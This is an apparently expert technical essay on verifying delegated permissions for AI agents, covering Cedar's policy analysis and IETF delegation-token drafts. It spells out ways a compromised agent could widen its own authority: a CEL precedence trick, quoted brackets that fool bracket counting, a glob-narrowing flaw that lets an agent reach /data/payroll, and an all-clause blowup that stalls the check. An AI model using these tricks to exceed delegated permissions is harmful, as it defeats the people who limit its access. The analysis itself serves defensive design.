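AWS's production service runs a Rust version of SymCert and the five analyses. Its developers have not proved the Rust code correct, but they test it every day by giving it and the Lean model the same random inputs and comparing the outputs. In November 2025, Cedar also published a Rust library for the analysis (Cedar, 2025). The library's core follows the Lean model closely, but the layer that applications call does not correspond directly to the model.

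Cedar's developers already used this method for the authorizer, which decides each request at run time, and for the validator. According to *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024), proving Rust code directly was not yet practical, and running compiled Lean code in production would have made the system hard to debug and maintain. The developers therefore proved properties of a short Lean model and tested the Rust code against it for six hours a day per test target, usually with millions of inputs.

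The proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, and random testing exposed 21 more in various components. One of the bugs was that the Rust code accepted octal numbers in IP addresses but the model didn't.

Random testing also missed bugs. The Rust evaluator once implemented the `in` operator incorrectly, and the tests never generated an input that exposed the error. Cedar's developers fixed the bug. Because `in` decides whether a payee belongs to "approved", a similar bug today could let an agent make a payment that the analysis had correctly ruled out. The number of test inputs can also overstate how thorough the testing was. In a typical run of one generator, 35.5% of the policy conditions were just "true" or "false", though a newer generator reduced this to 9.7%.

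AWS promises in its announcement that analysis results "exactly match" how policies behave in production. The proofs support this for the Lean model. For the Rust code, the evidence is extensive testing, which makes a mismatch unlikely but cannot rule one out.

### Trusting the application's data

The compiler needs well-typed policies, and Cedar's Lean interface calls the type checker to ensure this, so the assumption is unlikely to fail unnoticed.

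The assumptions about data hold only if the application avoids dangling references and sends requests and entities that match the schema. Suppose a child policy permits all payments to approved payees and has a separate rule that forbids amounts above 200. When requests match the schema, this child policy is contained in a parent policy that permits payments of up to 1000 to approved payees. If the application requests a payment to an approved payee but leaves out the amount, the child's forbid rule and the parent's permit rule both end in an error. Cedar ignores both rules, so the child policy allows the payment and the parent policy denies it.

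The analysis did not cover this request, because the schema makes the amount a required field. The application can prevent the problem by rejecting requests that do not match the schema instead of sending them to Cedar.

### What users can ask the open-source tools

AWS released the Lean compiler and its proofs as open source in June 2025, together with a command-line tool called Cedar Analysis. For each combination of principal type, action and resource type, the tool compares an old policy set with a new one and labels the new one equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. The new policy set is contained in the old one if every label is "equivalent" or "less permissive".

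The tool can also check a single policy set for mistakes. It reports permit rules that have no effect because another permit rule already covers all their requests or a forbid rule blocks them all. It also reports permit rules whose conditions can never be true, and actions for which the policy set denies every request. AWS presents the tool as a reference implementation for learning and experiments.

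Cedar's main command-line program now offers the analysis too. Version 4.11.1 has eleven checks, including containment, and prints a counterexample by default if a check fails. One check searches for any valid request on which a rule ends in a run-time error, so it would catch the earlier example's forbid rule, whose addition overflows.

Another check compares the conditions of two individual rules, which is useful when a developer edits a forbid rule. A policy set with only forbid rules denies everything, so any two such sets are contained in each other. To confirm that a rewritten forbid rule still blocks everything the old one did, the developer should instead check whether the new rule applies whenever the old one does.

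Cedar's source code for this program shows several limits that matter for automated use:

- Each run covers one principal type, one action and one resource type, so a script has to repeat the check for every combination in the schema.
- The program ignores policy templates (rules with blanks for a principal or resource) and only prints a warning. If a helper gets extra permissions through a template, the containment check does not take them into account.
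- When the user supplies the solver's location, the program stops the solver after 60 seconds.
- A failed check prints "DOES NOT HOLD", but the program still appears to exit with the code for success. A script that looks only at the exit code would then accept a child policy that is not contained in its parent.

### Measured query times

Torlak ran a demonstration tool, built on the Lean analyses, on all eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published. For each possible request environment, it checked whether any policy always allowed or always denied requests, and whether any policy was contained in or equivalent to another. The times are medians per query on a laptop-class processor:

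| Application | Policies | Queries | Generate (ms) | Solve (ms) | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocumentCloud | 15 | 448 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GitHub | 9 | 224 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HotelChains | 6 | 198 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| SalesOrgs | 10 | 318 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| StreamingService | 6 | 117 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TagsNRoles | 2 | 20 | 18 | 37 | 0 |
| TaxPreparer | 2 | 7 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| TinyTodo | 7 | 195 | 0 | 24 | 2 |

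In every application, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. The compiler probably often simplified a query so much that the solver had almost nothing to do, which would explain the solving times of zero. Checking a whole application took at most seven seconds. In three applications, the tool found policies that were redundant or that another policy made ineffective. Torlak considers these potential authoring mistakes.

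These results support running the analysis on every edit. They are weaker evidence that it is fast enough to run while an agent is waiting to delegate a task, because Torlak reports medians but no maximum or 99th percentile, so we don't know how long the slowest queries took. The largest application had only 15 policies, and people associated with Cedar published all of them. A company with hundreds of policies would have to measure its own checks, including how often the solver reaches its time limit.

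## Delegation tokens that compare regular expressions and CEL by their text

An enforcement point can check a delegated permission without a solver if the permission has to follow fixed rules about its form. Niyikiza proposed such rules in March 2026, in version 00 of the draft on Attenuating Authorization Tokens. Under these rules, the enforcement point compares ranges and lists by their structure, but it compares regular expressions (patterns that describe a set of strings) and Common Expression Language (CEL) conditions by their text. CEL is a small language from Google for writing true-or-false conditions over structured data.

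This check is syntactic and rejects whatever its rules do not cover. Cedar's analysis is semantic, because it compares the sets of requests that two policies allow, regardless of how the policies are worded.

Niyikiza's draft is an individual submission to the IETF, not a standard. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless its author renews it. In October 2026, the latest version on the IETF's page was still 01, from June, with an expiry date of 17 December. In June, Niyikiza asked the mailing list of the IETF's OAuth group to review the comparison rules and to say whether the problem was within the group's scope. He works for Tenuo, a company that has implemented the format.

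### How a permission travels down a chain

OAuth is a widely used standard for issuing access tokens. Under its existing rules for exchanging tokens, an agent has to contact the authorization server each time it needs a narrower one. In Niyikiza's format, the server signs only the first token in a chain. Each token lists the tools its holder may call, with constraints on their arguments. It also contains an expiry time, a limit on further delegation and the holder's public key. To delegate to a helper, the holder writes and signs a child token that contains the helper's public key and a hash of the parent token (a short fingerprint of its exact bytes). The holder can do this without a network connection.

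With each tool call, the helper sends the whole chain and a signature over the tool's name and arguments, which proves that it has the matching private key. For every parent and child in the chain, the enforcement point checks that:

- the parent's holder signed the child, and the hash matches
- the child neither outlives the parent nor exceeds the limit on delegation
- the child lists no tool that the parent lacks
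- each constraint in the child is at least as narrow as the parent's constraint on the same argument

If every link passes, the enforcement point tests the call against the last token only.

A token has no entity store to consult, so in the payment example the issuer would copy the approved payees into the parent token as a list and add a range up to 1000 for the amount. A child token that lists Harbor Paper then fails, because the parent's list doesn't include it. But if the company later stops approving a payee, an agent can still pay it until the token expires, which is one reason to keep lifetimes short.

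If a token constrains any argument of a tool, a call to that tool must supply exactly the arguments the token names. A payment that omits the amount therefore fails, whereas the Cedar application in the previous section could allow such a payment if it sent requests that did not match its schema. A child token must name the same arguments as its parent, because a child that added a constraint on a memo line, for example, would describe only calls that the parent rejects. The child may add constraints freely only where the parent allows a tool without any constraints.

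### Version 00's rules for each type

Niyikiza defined thirteen types of constraint in version 00:

| Type | The argument must | A child of the same type passes if |
|---|---|---|
| `exact` | equal a value | the values are identical |
| `range` | lie within bounds | its bounds are no looser |
| `one_of` | be in a list | its list is a subset |
| `not_one_of` | not be in a list | its list is a superset |
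| `contains` | be a list that includes certain elements | it requires at least the same elements |
| `subset` | be a list with only certain elements | it allows no additional elements |
| `wildcard` | be present | always |
| `pattern` | match a glob, such as `/data/*` | the texts are identical, or both end in one `*` and the child's fixed beginning extends the parent's |
| `regex` | match a regular expression | the texts are identical |
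| `cel` | satisfy a CEL expression | it repeats the parent's text and adds bracketed clauses |
| `not` | violate a nested constraint | the nested constraints are identical |
| `all` | satisfy every nested constraint | each of the parent's constraints has its own, equally narrow or narrower counterpart |
| `any` | satisfy at least one nested constraint | each of its constraints is at least as narrow as one of the parent's |

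A single exact value may also replace a range, list, glob or regular expression that accepts it, and anything may replace a wildcard. The enforcement point must reject every other combination of types. For example, a child that allows only the amounts 100 and 200 cannot replace a range up to 1000, because no rule lets a list replace a range.

These rules are deliberately incomplete. Niyikiza claims they are sound, but the glob rule contradicts the draft's definition of `*`, as the next section shows.

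The rule for `all` requires a search for a way to pair the parent's constraints with the child's. Suppose the parent limits the same amount to 1000 and to 500, and the child limits it to 400 and to 800. If the check pairs 400 with 1000, only 800 is left to pair with 500, and it is too high. The check must then backtrack and pair 800 with 1000 and 400 with 500. Each child constraint can match only one parent constraint, so a child with a single limit of 100 fails, although it is narrower than both of the parent's limits.

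The rule for `any` misses cases where two of the parent's constraints together cover one of the child's. If the parent allows 0 to 100 or 100 to 200, the check rejects a child that allows 50 to 150. Comparing IAM's `logs*` patterns one pair at a time had the same weakness.

Adding values to a list inside `not` narrows the permission. If the parent excludes "a" and "b", a child that also excludes "c" is narrower, but the check rejects it. To verify that the child is narrower, the check would have to run the comparison in reverse, which Niyikiza considers too likely to make implementations disagree. For simple lists, an issuer can avoid this problem by using `not_one_of`, which accepts longer lists.

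### Why a CEL clause needs brackets

Suppose the parent's CEL expression is `amount < 10000`. A valid child repeats it in brackets and adds a bracketed clause:

```
(amount < 10000) && (amount > 50)
```

A check that only looked for the parent's text followed by `&&` would also accept this expression, which Niyikiza gives as an attack:

```
(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000
```

In CEL, "and" (`&&`) binds more tightly than "or" (`||`), much as multiplication binds more tightly than addition. CEL therefore reads the expression as

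```
((amount < 10000) && true) || (amount < 1000000)
```

Any amount below a million satisfies the second half, so the child allows payments up to a hundred times the parent's limit. If the attacker has to put the addition in brackets, the result is

```
(amount < 10000) && (true || amount < 1000000)
```

The bracketed clause is always true, so the original limit remains. In general, if $P$ is the parent and $C$ is the added clause, the brackets guarantee that the child means $P \land C$. This is contained in $P$ whatever $C$ is, so the check doesn't need to analyze $C$.

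The brackets around the parent make the new condition apply to all of it. Without them, adding `&& (c)` to the parent `a || b` gives `a || (b && c)`. This is still contained in the parent, but `c` doesn't apply to `a`, so the child is wider than its author intended.

Niyikiza tells implementers to verify the form by counting brackets and forbids them to evaluate the expression. He does not mention brackets inside quoted text, which would make a simple count unsafe:

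```
(amount < 10000) && ("(" != "") || (")" != "")
```

A program that counts every bracket treats everything after `&&` as one clause, because it counts the quoted "(" as open until the end. CEL ignores the quoted brackets and parses the expression as an "or" at the top level. The last part of that "or" is always true, so the child allows any amount. A safe implementation has to recognise quoted strings before it counts brackets.

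Read literally, the rule also disallows an unchanged copy of the parent, so a holder who wants to pass on the same condition has to add something like `&& (true)`. A holder who wants to rewrite the condition more simply must ask the root issuer for a new token, which can't be done offline.

### What version 01 removed

In June, Niyikiza removed globs, regular expressions, CEL and `not` from the core vocabulary, leaving nine types: `exact`, `range`, `one_of`, `not_one_of`, `contains`, `subset`, `wildcard`, `all` and `any`. He explains that core types should have simple rules that always give the same answer and do not depend on a data format. The draft's example token therefore changed from the glob `/data/*` to a list of two files.

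Version 01 also relaxes the rule for `all`. Version 00 paired only constraints of the same type, but version 01 can also pair an exact value with a range.

Anyone who wants to use regular expressions or CEL must now define and register an extension type for them. Enforcement points must deny a call if they encounter a constraint type they do not support. The registry would exist only if the IETF published the draft, so for now there is no agreed way to use either in these tokens.

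Niyikiza reports that a search with Alloy, the modelling tool that Fisler and colleagues tried on XACML, found no counterexample to the remaining rules among cases with up to 8 constraints and 8 values. In June he was still working on checking the numeric and structural rules with the SMT solver Z3. Here a solver checks the rules once, when they are designed, instead of checking each new permission.

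### Why not decide containment for regular expressions?

Containment is decidable for strict regular expressions, which combine characters only by sequence, choice and repetition. A program can use finite automata to look for a string that matches A but not B, as it can for IAM's wildcard patterns.

Niyikiza does not dispute this. He says that version 00 specifies neither a dialect of regular expressions nor a portable way to compare them, and he requires any two implementations to give the same answer. The amount of computation the comparison takes and the problem of backreferences also support his choice, though he mentions neither.

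The difficulty is in finding the strings that do not match B, because the program first has to turn B into an automaton that is in exactly one state at a time. This automaton can be exponentially larger than B. For example, a short expression can match every string whose 40th character from the end is an a. But an automaton that reads the string from left to right needs a separate state for each possible set of positions of a in the last 40 characters, which makes $2^{40}$ states, or about a trillion.

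Better methods avoid building the whole automaton, but Meyer and Stockmeyer showed in the early 1970s that the problem is PSPACE-complete. The construction for IAM's wildcards also proves that the problem is PSPACE-hard, which is half of this result, because regular expressions can express the same patterns. They write `*` as `.*` and `?` as `.`, and a single expression can combine a list of patterns with "or".

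Zelkova has similar worst cases and still answers 99% of its queries in a fraction of a second. But an enforcement point for agents must also withstand attacks, because a compromised agent can write its own child token and could choose a pattern that takes hours to check. A time limit would prevent that, but then a fast machine might accept a token that a slow one refuses.

Differences between regex dialects are a more common problem. In Python, `\d` matches a digit in any script, while in JavaScript it matches only 0 to 9. A child with the pattern `\d+` is therefore contained in a parent with `[0-9]+` in JavaScript but not in Python. Text comparison rejects the child in both cases. Identical patterns are safe in any dialect if the same program interprets both.

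This does not remove the disagreement entirely. Version 00 lets an exact value replace a regular expression that it matches, so the enforcement point still has to run the expression. A value written in Arabic digits would pass in Python and fail in JavaScript. Niyikiza required identical results for this test too, which is impossible without a standard dialect. Version 01 solves this more consistently by removing the type from the core.

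Many dialects also have features that go beyond regular expressions in the strict sense, such as backreferences, which match a repeat of earlier text. The pattern `(.+)\1` matches any text that consists of the same piece twice, such as "abab". No finite automaton can recognise these texts, because the piece can have any length.

Backreferences make containment undecidable in general. A pattern that can compare pieces of text of any length can match every incorrect record of a program's run, just as the grammars used to prove the result for recursive Datalog can. A semantic check would therefore have to ban backreferences, and every verifier would have to enforce the same ban.

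Text comparison is a reasonable choice for a format that many independent programs must verify. But it prevents a holder further down the chain from replacing a regular expression with a narrower one. The holder can only copy the expression or replace it with one exact value.

### Containment for CEL

Evaluation of a CEL expression always finishes, because CEL has no general loops or recursion. Deciding whether one expression contains another can still be hard, because containment covers all possible inputs and CEL can test every element of a list. Cedar's designers rejected such list tests because they could not analyse them.

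Niyikiza defines no general containment procedure for CEL, and none can exist for the whole language if inputs can have any size. The argument resembles the one for Rego. Take any program M and let the tool's argument be a list called `steps`, which is supposed to record a run of M. Each entry has an identifier made of x's, one longer at every step. This expression accepts exactly the lists that contain a finished run:

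```
steps.exists(s, s.id == "" && START) &&
steps.all(s, s.state == "stop" ||
  steps.exists(t, t.id == s.id + "x" && NEXT))
```

`START` means that s describes M at the beginning, and `NEXT` means that t describes M one step after s. Both conditions are easy to write in CEL. A machine with two counters can carry out any computation, and an entry can store each counter as a string of x's, so adding one to a counter means adding an x.

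If the expression is true, the list has a starting entry, and every entry in which M has not halted has a successor. Identifiers increase along the sequence, so it never returns to an earlier entry. Because the list is finite, the sequence must end, and it can end only at an entry in which M has halted. The expression is therefore contained in `false` exactly when M never halts, and no procedure can decide this for every M.

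Containment is much easier to decide for CEL expressions that only compare fixed fields with constants and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not", because a program can translate them into SMT formulas as it would Cedar conditions. Someone would have to define this subset precisely and reject everything outside it. Version 00's text rule instead accepts any CEL clause and guarantees containment, but it refuses every rewritten condition.

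### Requirements for new constraint types

Both versions let others define extension types, as long as the definition includes a procedure for comparing two constraints. Niyikiza requires the procedure to have three properties:

- **Decidable:** It always finishes, and it does not depend on solving problems that are undecidable or computationally intractable in general.
- **Sound:** If it accepts a child, every value that satisfies the child also satisfies the parent.
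- **Deterministic:** Two independent implementations always give the same answer.

Completeness is not on the list, so a procedure may refuse children that are narrower than their parents. If the language does not allow a general comparison, the definition must use a cautious rule that compares text and include an argument that the rule is sound.

An example extension in version 00 shows how easily such definitions go wrong. It accepts a file path if the path begins with a given root, so the root `/data` also allows `/database/payroll`. Niyikiza corrected this in version 01 by comparing whole folder names.

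Another example, for web addresses, has an optional list of allowed domains. A child passes if its list is a subset of its parent's. But the definition treats an empty list as "no restriction". An empty list is a subset of every list, so the rule, read literally, lets a child remove its parent's restriction. Version 01 no longer includes this example.

In an appendix to version 00, Niyikiza advised anyone who needed richer conditions to look for an authorization language with decidable containment and existing tools, but he didn't recommend one. In version 01, he names Cedar as an example, again without recommending a specific language. He adds that the extension must define how an enforcement point compares two policies, because being able to evaluate a policy is not enough.

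Cedar would not fit these requirements as it stands. Containment for Cedar is at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability, so the first requirement, read strictly, rules out comparing policies in the full language. A solver with a time limit also fails the third requirement, because its answer depends on the machine.

The agent that creates the child could avoid both problems by running the solver itself and attaching the resulting proof to the token. The enforcement point would then only have to check the proof, which is more predictable than running the solver. Niyikiza explicitly allows tokens that carry proofs. Cedar's command-line tool does not request proofs from its solver, so someone would first have to add that feature.

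### Macaroons and Biscuit: adding conditions without comparing them

Older token formats avoid the comparison. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced macaroons in 2014. The holder of a macaroon can add conditions but cannot remove or change any, and a service that receives the macaroon tests all of them.

A chain of codes protects the conditions. HMAC is a function that computes a code from a secret key and a message, and nobody can work back from the code to the key. With $k$ for the service's secret key:

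$$\begin{aligned}
s_0 &= \text{HMAC}(k, \text{identifier})\\
s_i &= \text{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, \text{condition}_i)
\end{aligned}$$

The holder has only the latest code, which is enough to compute the next one when adding a condition. Removing the last condition would require the previous code, which the holder cannot recover. The service knows $k$, so it can recompute the whole chain.

If a child is its parent with the condition $C$ added, then

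$$\text{allowed}(\text{child}) = \text{allowed}(\text{parent}) \cap \text{allowed}(C)$$

This is a subset of what the parent allows, for any $C$ in any language. The conditions can use regular expressions with backreferences or arbitrary programs, since the service only has to evaluate them on one request.

But a service needs the secret key to verify a macaroon, and anyone with that key can also create new ones. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) rejects macaroons for this reason, since an agent's tools may run on machines that the issuer doesn't trust.

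Biscuit keeps the principle but uses public-key signatures, so a verifier needs no secret. Its conditions are written in a variant of Datalog, and a holder narrows a token by adding a block with further checks. A block can also contain facts and rules, which Biscuit by default hides from the original token's rules and from the service's own policy so that they don't create new permissions. Nobody has to compare two Datalog programs, which would be undecidable if both were recursive. But every verifier needs a Datalog engine, which Niyikiza wanted to avoid.

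The CEL rule in version 00 applies the same principle within a single expression, since the holder keeps the parent's condition and only adds to it. The other rules compare constraints because a child's constraint replaces its parent's, and the enforcement point tests the call only against the last token.

The format could have avoided this by having the enforcement point, which already receives every token in the chain, test each call against all of them and allow it only if every token permits it. If a child token had a wider regular expression than its parent, the parent's expression would still block the extra calls. Holders could also rewrite constraints in any form.

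Comparing the tokens has other advantages, however. The last token contains the helper's complete authority, so a person or program can read it without working out what several conditions have in common. A child token that is broader than its parent also fails on its first use, even if the call is harmless, which can expose a faulty or compromised agent. Whether these advantages justify giving up narrower regular expressions depends on how often agents need such expressions, and neither version of the draft gives evidence on that.

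### The WIMSE delegation-chain draft

A second individual Internet-Draft, addressed to the IETF's group on software identities (WIMSE), uses a similar chain of tokens with a smaller vocabulary. The August version, *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026), already included the aim of converging with Niyikiza's proposal. Version 01 followed in September.

Asor describes permitted operations by names with dots, such as `crm.read` for reading customer records. A wildcard may appear only at the end, after a dot. The name `crm.*` covers `crm.read`, `crm.x.y.z` and the narrower wildcard `crm.x.*`, but not `crmx.read`. Because the wildcard matches names at any depth, comparing the beginnings of two names is enough to decide correctly whether one covers the other.

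Constraints can set a maximum or minimum, list allowed or forbidden values, require a string to begin with certain text, or limit a value's rank on an ordered scale. One such scale describes where an agent may send data: nowhere, to internal systems, or anywhere. Constraints cannot use regular expressions or CEL. The child must keep every constraint its parent has and may add others.

Asor defines the child's authority as the overlap between what the parent has and what the agent asks for, so the agent does not have to guess which request will pass. If the parent's maximum is 1000, the child gets 1000 when the agent asks for 5000, and 200 when it asks for 200. The enforcement point still compares every link, because a compromised holder could sign a token without computing it this way.

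A constraint that a path must begin with `/data/` still allows `/data/../payroll`, which many systems resolve to a folder outside `/data`. The tool would then open a file that the issuer never meant to include, even though the comparison between parent and child was correct. Version 01 of Niyikiza's draft avoids this in its file-path example by resolving `..` first.

Creating a narrower token does not cancel the wider one in either format. Neil, replying to Niyikiza on the OAuth list, asked what stops a tool-calling agent from sending a parent token back to the agent above it. Niyikiza's draft requires the holder of the last token in the chain to sign tool calls, so a helper cannot use its parent's token without the parent's private key. But the draft defines this signature only for tool calls, so applications that pass tokens between agents need their own protection against replay. Asor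 also binds each token to its holder's key, and recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for the tokens that agents use to act.

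## The same narrowing checked by text and by solver

Version 00 of Niyikiza's draft compares some constraints by value and others by text, so whether a narrowing passes can depend on how the holder writes it. In the table below, "solver" means a semantic check that searches for an argument value that the child accepts and the parent rejects. The check uses the draft's definition of each constraint and assumes that a regular expression must match the whole value.

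| Parent | Child | Contained? | Version 00 | Solver | Can Cedar express both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `range`: at most 1000 | `range`: at most 200 | yes | accepts | accepts | yes |
| `range`: at most 200 | `range`: at most 1000 | no | rejects | rejects | yes |
| `cel`: `amount <= 1000` | `cel`: `amount <= 200` | yes | rejects | accepts | yes |
| `regex`: `INV-[0-9]+` | `regex`: `INV-2026[0-9]+` | yes | rejects | accepts | no |
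| `not` one of: travel, gifts | `not` one of: travel, gifts, hardware | yes | rejects | accepts | yes |
| `all`: at most 1000; at least 1 | `all`: 1 to 200 | yes | rejects | accepts | yes |
| `any`: 0 to 100; 100 to 200 | `any`: 50 to 150 | yes | rejects | accepts | yes |
| `pattern`: `/data/*.pdf` | `pattern`: `/data/q3-*.pdf` | yes | rejects | accepts | yes |
| `pattern`: `/data/*` | `pattern`: `/data/rep*` | yes | accepts | accepts | yes |
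| `pattern`: `/data/*` | `pattern`: `/data/reports/*` | no | accepts | rejects | yes |

The solver gives the correct answer in every row. Because its rules are simple, version 00 rejects six children that are narrower than their parents. It also accepts one child that is not contained in its parent.

### How the solver reaches its verdicts

The limit falls from 1000 to 200 in both the first and third rows. Version 00 compares the two numbers for a `range`, but for `cel` it searches the child for the parent's text and does not find it. A solver gets the same formula in both cases, $m \le 200 \land m > 1000$, which has no solution.

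For `all` and `any`, version 00 compares clauses one pair at a time, while a solver considers them together. These are the two formulas for a counterexample:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{all:}\quad & 1 \le m \le 200 \land (m > 1000 \lor m < 1)\\
\text{any:}\quad & 50 \le m \le 150 \land \lnot(0 \le m \le 100 \lor 100 \le m \le 200)
\end{aligned}$$

Neither has a solution. In the second, the parent's two ranges meet at 100, so an amount outside both is either below 0 or above 200.

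For the invoice numbers, a program can run two finite automata side by side. The parent's automaton reads "INV-", accepts at the first digit and keeps accepting as more digits follow. The child's automaton reads "INV-2026" and accepts after one more digit, when the parent's is already accepting. The program lists every pair of states that the two automata can reach together and finds none in which the child's automaton accepts and the parent's does not.

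The result depends on the assumption that a pattern must match the whole value. Version 00 does not state this assumption, and many programming libraries search for a match anywhere in the text. With such a search, `[0-9]+a` is contained in `[0-9]+`, because any text that matches the first pattern contains a digit. If the whole value must match, "1a" is a counterexample. A semantic check would need to use whichever convention applies.

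### Rewording a rejected child

The six rejections are less of a problem than they look, because a holder can often write the same permission in a form that version 00 accepts. For the CEL pair, that form is

```
(amount <= 1000) && (amount <= 200)
```

If a condition $C$ is contained in $P$, then $P \land C$ means the same as $C$, so every narrowing of a CEL expression can be written in an acceptable form. The `any` child's range can be split into 50 to 100 and 100 to 150. The `all` child's only clause can be repeated so that each of the parent's clauses has a matching clause.

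A holder cannot do this alone for the regular expression, the glob or the exclusion list inside `not`. But the issuer can prepare for it by placing the constraint inside `all`:

```
parent: all( regex "INV-[0-9]+" )
child:  all( regex "INV-[0-9]+", regex "INV-2026[0-9]+" )
```

Under the rule for `all`, the child must keep the parent's clause unchanged and may add any others. This applies the principle behind macaroons within a single constraint.

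Tokens grow this way because they keep every older clause. Niyikiza recommends limiting each constraint's value to 4 KB and each tool to 64 constraints, which leaves room for short chains.

Keeping the parent's condition also hides mistakes. Suppose the owner of the payment agent adds the parent's condition to the first child policy, the one for suppliers. The result is safe, but the helper's payment to Harbor Paper now fails at run time, and the owner may not find out until then. A solver comparing the two original policies would have shown this payment in advance. So a solver can help the person who writes a permission even if the enforcement point doesn't need one.

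### The glob rule accepts a child with new access

In version 00, `*` matches any sequence of characters that does not contain a path separator, but the narrowing rule for globs compares only how the two patterns begin. Niyikiza gives `/data/reports/*` as a valid narrowing of `/data/*`.

The child accepts the value `/data/reports/q3` because its `*` only has to match `q3`. The parent rejects it because its `*` would have to match `reports/q3`, which contains a separator. The two patterns have no value in common, because every value the child accepts has another separator after `/data/` and no value the parent accepts does. The rule is therefore unsound by the draft's own definitions, although the draft states that its text rules never accept a child that is not contained in its parent.

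An agent could exploit this, because the enforcement point checks a call against only the last token in the chain. Suppose an agent may read `/data/*` and delegate once more. It can sign a child token for `/data/payroll/*` and use it to open `/data/payroll/2026`. The agent can do this alone, because version 00 lets a holder issue a child token to its own key if the token's type stays the same.

The rule also makes the result depend on the intermediate steps. Version 00 rejects a direct step from `/data/*` to the exact value `/data/reports/q3`, because the value does not match the parent's pattern. If the holder first narrows to `/data/reports/*` and then to the exact value, both steps pass.

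The harm from this mismatch depends on what the issuer meant. In the notes on an example token, Niyikiza describes `/data/*` as covering "the full /data subtree", which fits the narrowing rule but contradicts the definition of `*`. An issuer who reads the pattern this way meant to grant access to the subfolders, but an agent can also get into them when the issuer relied on the definition to keep it out.

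Either of two simple changes would fix this. The first is to let `*` match separators, so that a longer beginning always gives a narrower pattern. The second is to forbid adding any text to the beginning that can match a separator. This would still allow `/data/rep*`, but the added text could not include `?` or a set such as `[!a]`, because version 00 lets both match a separator. An enforcement point that tested each call against every token in the chain would also block the extra access, whatever the narrowing rule allowed.

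In version 01, Niyikiza removed globs instead of correcting the rule, so an extension type for globs would need a new rule. In March, Niyikiza wrote that verification of the text-based rules was still in progress and advised implementers to treat them with caution.

Version 00 also has a smaller error in an example involving the type `any`. The example allows the exact value `pdf` to replace the glob `*.pdf`, but `pdf` has no dot, so it doesn't match the glob. The rule itself is correct. Version 01 uses a list instead.

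### Which constraints Cedar can express

A solver would find the glob counterexample only if someone translated the patterns correctly. In Cedar's `like`, the wildcard can match separators, so the parent needs a second condition:

```
context.path like "/data/*" &&
!(context.path like "/data/*/*")
```

The second line excludes paths with another separator after `/data/`. If the translator treats the child in the same way, the solver can return `/data/reports/q3` as a counterexample. If the translator copies both globs into `like` unchanged, the solver proves containment, because containment holds under Cedar's definition of `*`. That proof would be correct for the wrong formula, and the enforcement point would make the same mistake as version 00.

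Cedar can express nine of the ten pairs. It also has equivalents for all nine core types in version 01, including `subset`, which requires every element of a list to be on an approved list:

```
["red", "green"].containsAll(context.tags)
```

Some token values do not map directly onto Cedar's types. A token's list may mix text and numbers, while Cedar's validator requires all elements of a set to have the same type. Token amounts may also be fractional, so a Cedar policy would have to use the `decimal` type or count in cents.

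The exception is the regular expression. The closest Cedar condition is `like "INV-*"`, which also accepts "INV-abc". In principle, a policy could exclude every character other than the ten digits, but it would need a separate pattern for each excluded Unicode character, which is impractical. It would be better for the application to split each invoice number into a year and a serial number, which Cedar can compare as integers. The result then depends on the code that does the splitting.

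Cedar also has no equivalent of the glob `?`. Comparing such constraints directly requires finite automata or an SMT solver's theory of strings with regular expressions.

### What each check costs

Most of the text rules are fast. Niyikiza points out that counting brackets in a CEL expression takes time proportional to its length. But the rule for `all` can be slow if a program follows the published pseudocode, which tries one pairing of clauses after another.

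Suppose the parent has eleven clauses that say "at most 1000" and a twelfth that says "at most 10", while all twelve of the child's clauses say "at most 500". None of the child's clauses can pair with the parent's twelfth, but each can pair with any of the other eleven, so the pseudocode tries all $12!$ arrangements, about 479 million, before it rejects the child. Holders may add clauses to an `all`, so a compromised agent with two delegations left could create both the parent and child tokens itself. Both versions of the draft allow implementers to use Hopcroft-Karp, a standard matching algorithm that avoids trying every arrangement, and a public enforcement point should treat its use as a requirement.

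Cedar's analysis takes longer in ordinary cases. The slowest median in Torlak's measurements was 55 milliseconds per query. At that rate, a chain of four delegations would take about 0.2 seconds. But the enforcement point does not have to repeat the analysis for every call. Because signed tokens cannot change, the enforcement point can store the result for each parent and child under their hashes. The result stays valid when group memberships change, but a new schema would require a new check.

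A solver's time limit makes its answer depend on the machine, but version 00 has a similar problem when it tests calls. Niyikiza recommends time limits for these tests because regular expressions can take extremely long on some inputs and CEL expressions can take a lot of computation to evaluate.

Cedar's existing analysis would require every enforcement point to install and update the solver cvc5 as well as Cedar's compiler. That may be acceptable on a company's servers, but the draft also mentions embedded systems and machines without a network connection.

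Implementations can disagree even when the rules are simple. Suppose a parent allows amounts below 1000 and a child allows amounts of at most 200. Under the rule for `range`, a bound's "inclusivity may only become more restrictive". The child passes if this applies only when the two bounds are equal, as the draft's example suggests, but fails if it always applies, because the child's bound is inclusive and the parent's is not. Version 01 has the same wording. A semantic check has only one correct answer here, so implementations of it can disagree only because of bugs, time limits or different inputs.

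One of those inputs is Cedar's schema, which a token would have to identify, for example by hash. Text comparison needs no schema, but the parties must still agree on what each argument means. For this reason, Niyikiza recommended in version 00 that a tool's identifier include a version number or a hash of its content.

### Where to run the check

Many of these drawbacks disappear if the authorization server runs the solver before it issues a narrower token. The system then needs only one implementation and one schema, and the solver can have a longer time limit because no tool call is waiting. Enforcement points only verify the server's signature. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) records the chain of delegations in a field of the access token, which would suit this arrangement. However, agents must reach the server whenever they delegate, which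 Niyikiza wanted to avoid.

If agents sign child tokens themselves, the enforcement point has to compare each parent token with its child. Asor takes this approach too, as does *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026), which sends the chain in an HTTP header. The verifier rejects the chain if any link widens the scope, loosens a condition or extends the expiry time. This comparison happens while a tool call is waiting, so it should be fast and predictable, which favours the text rules.

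The delegating agent can also run the solver before it signs. This catches honest mistakes early, but a compromised agent would skip the check. The enforcement point therefore needs a proof it can verify.

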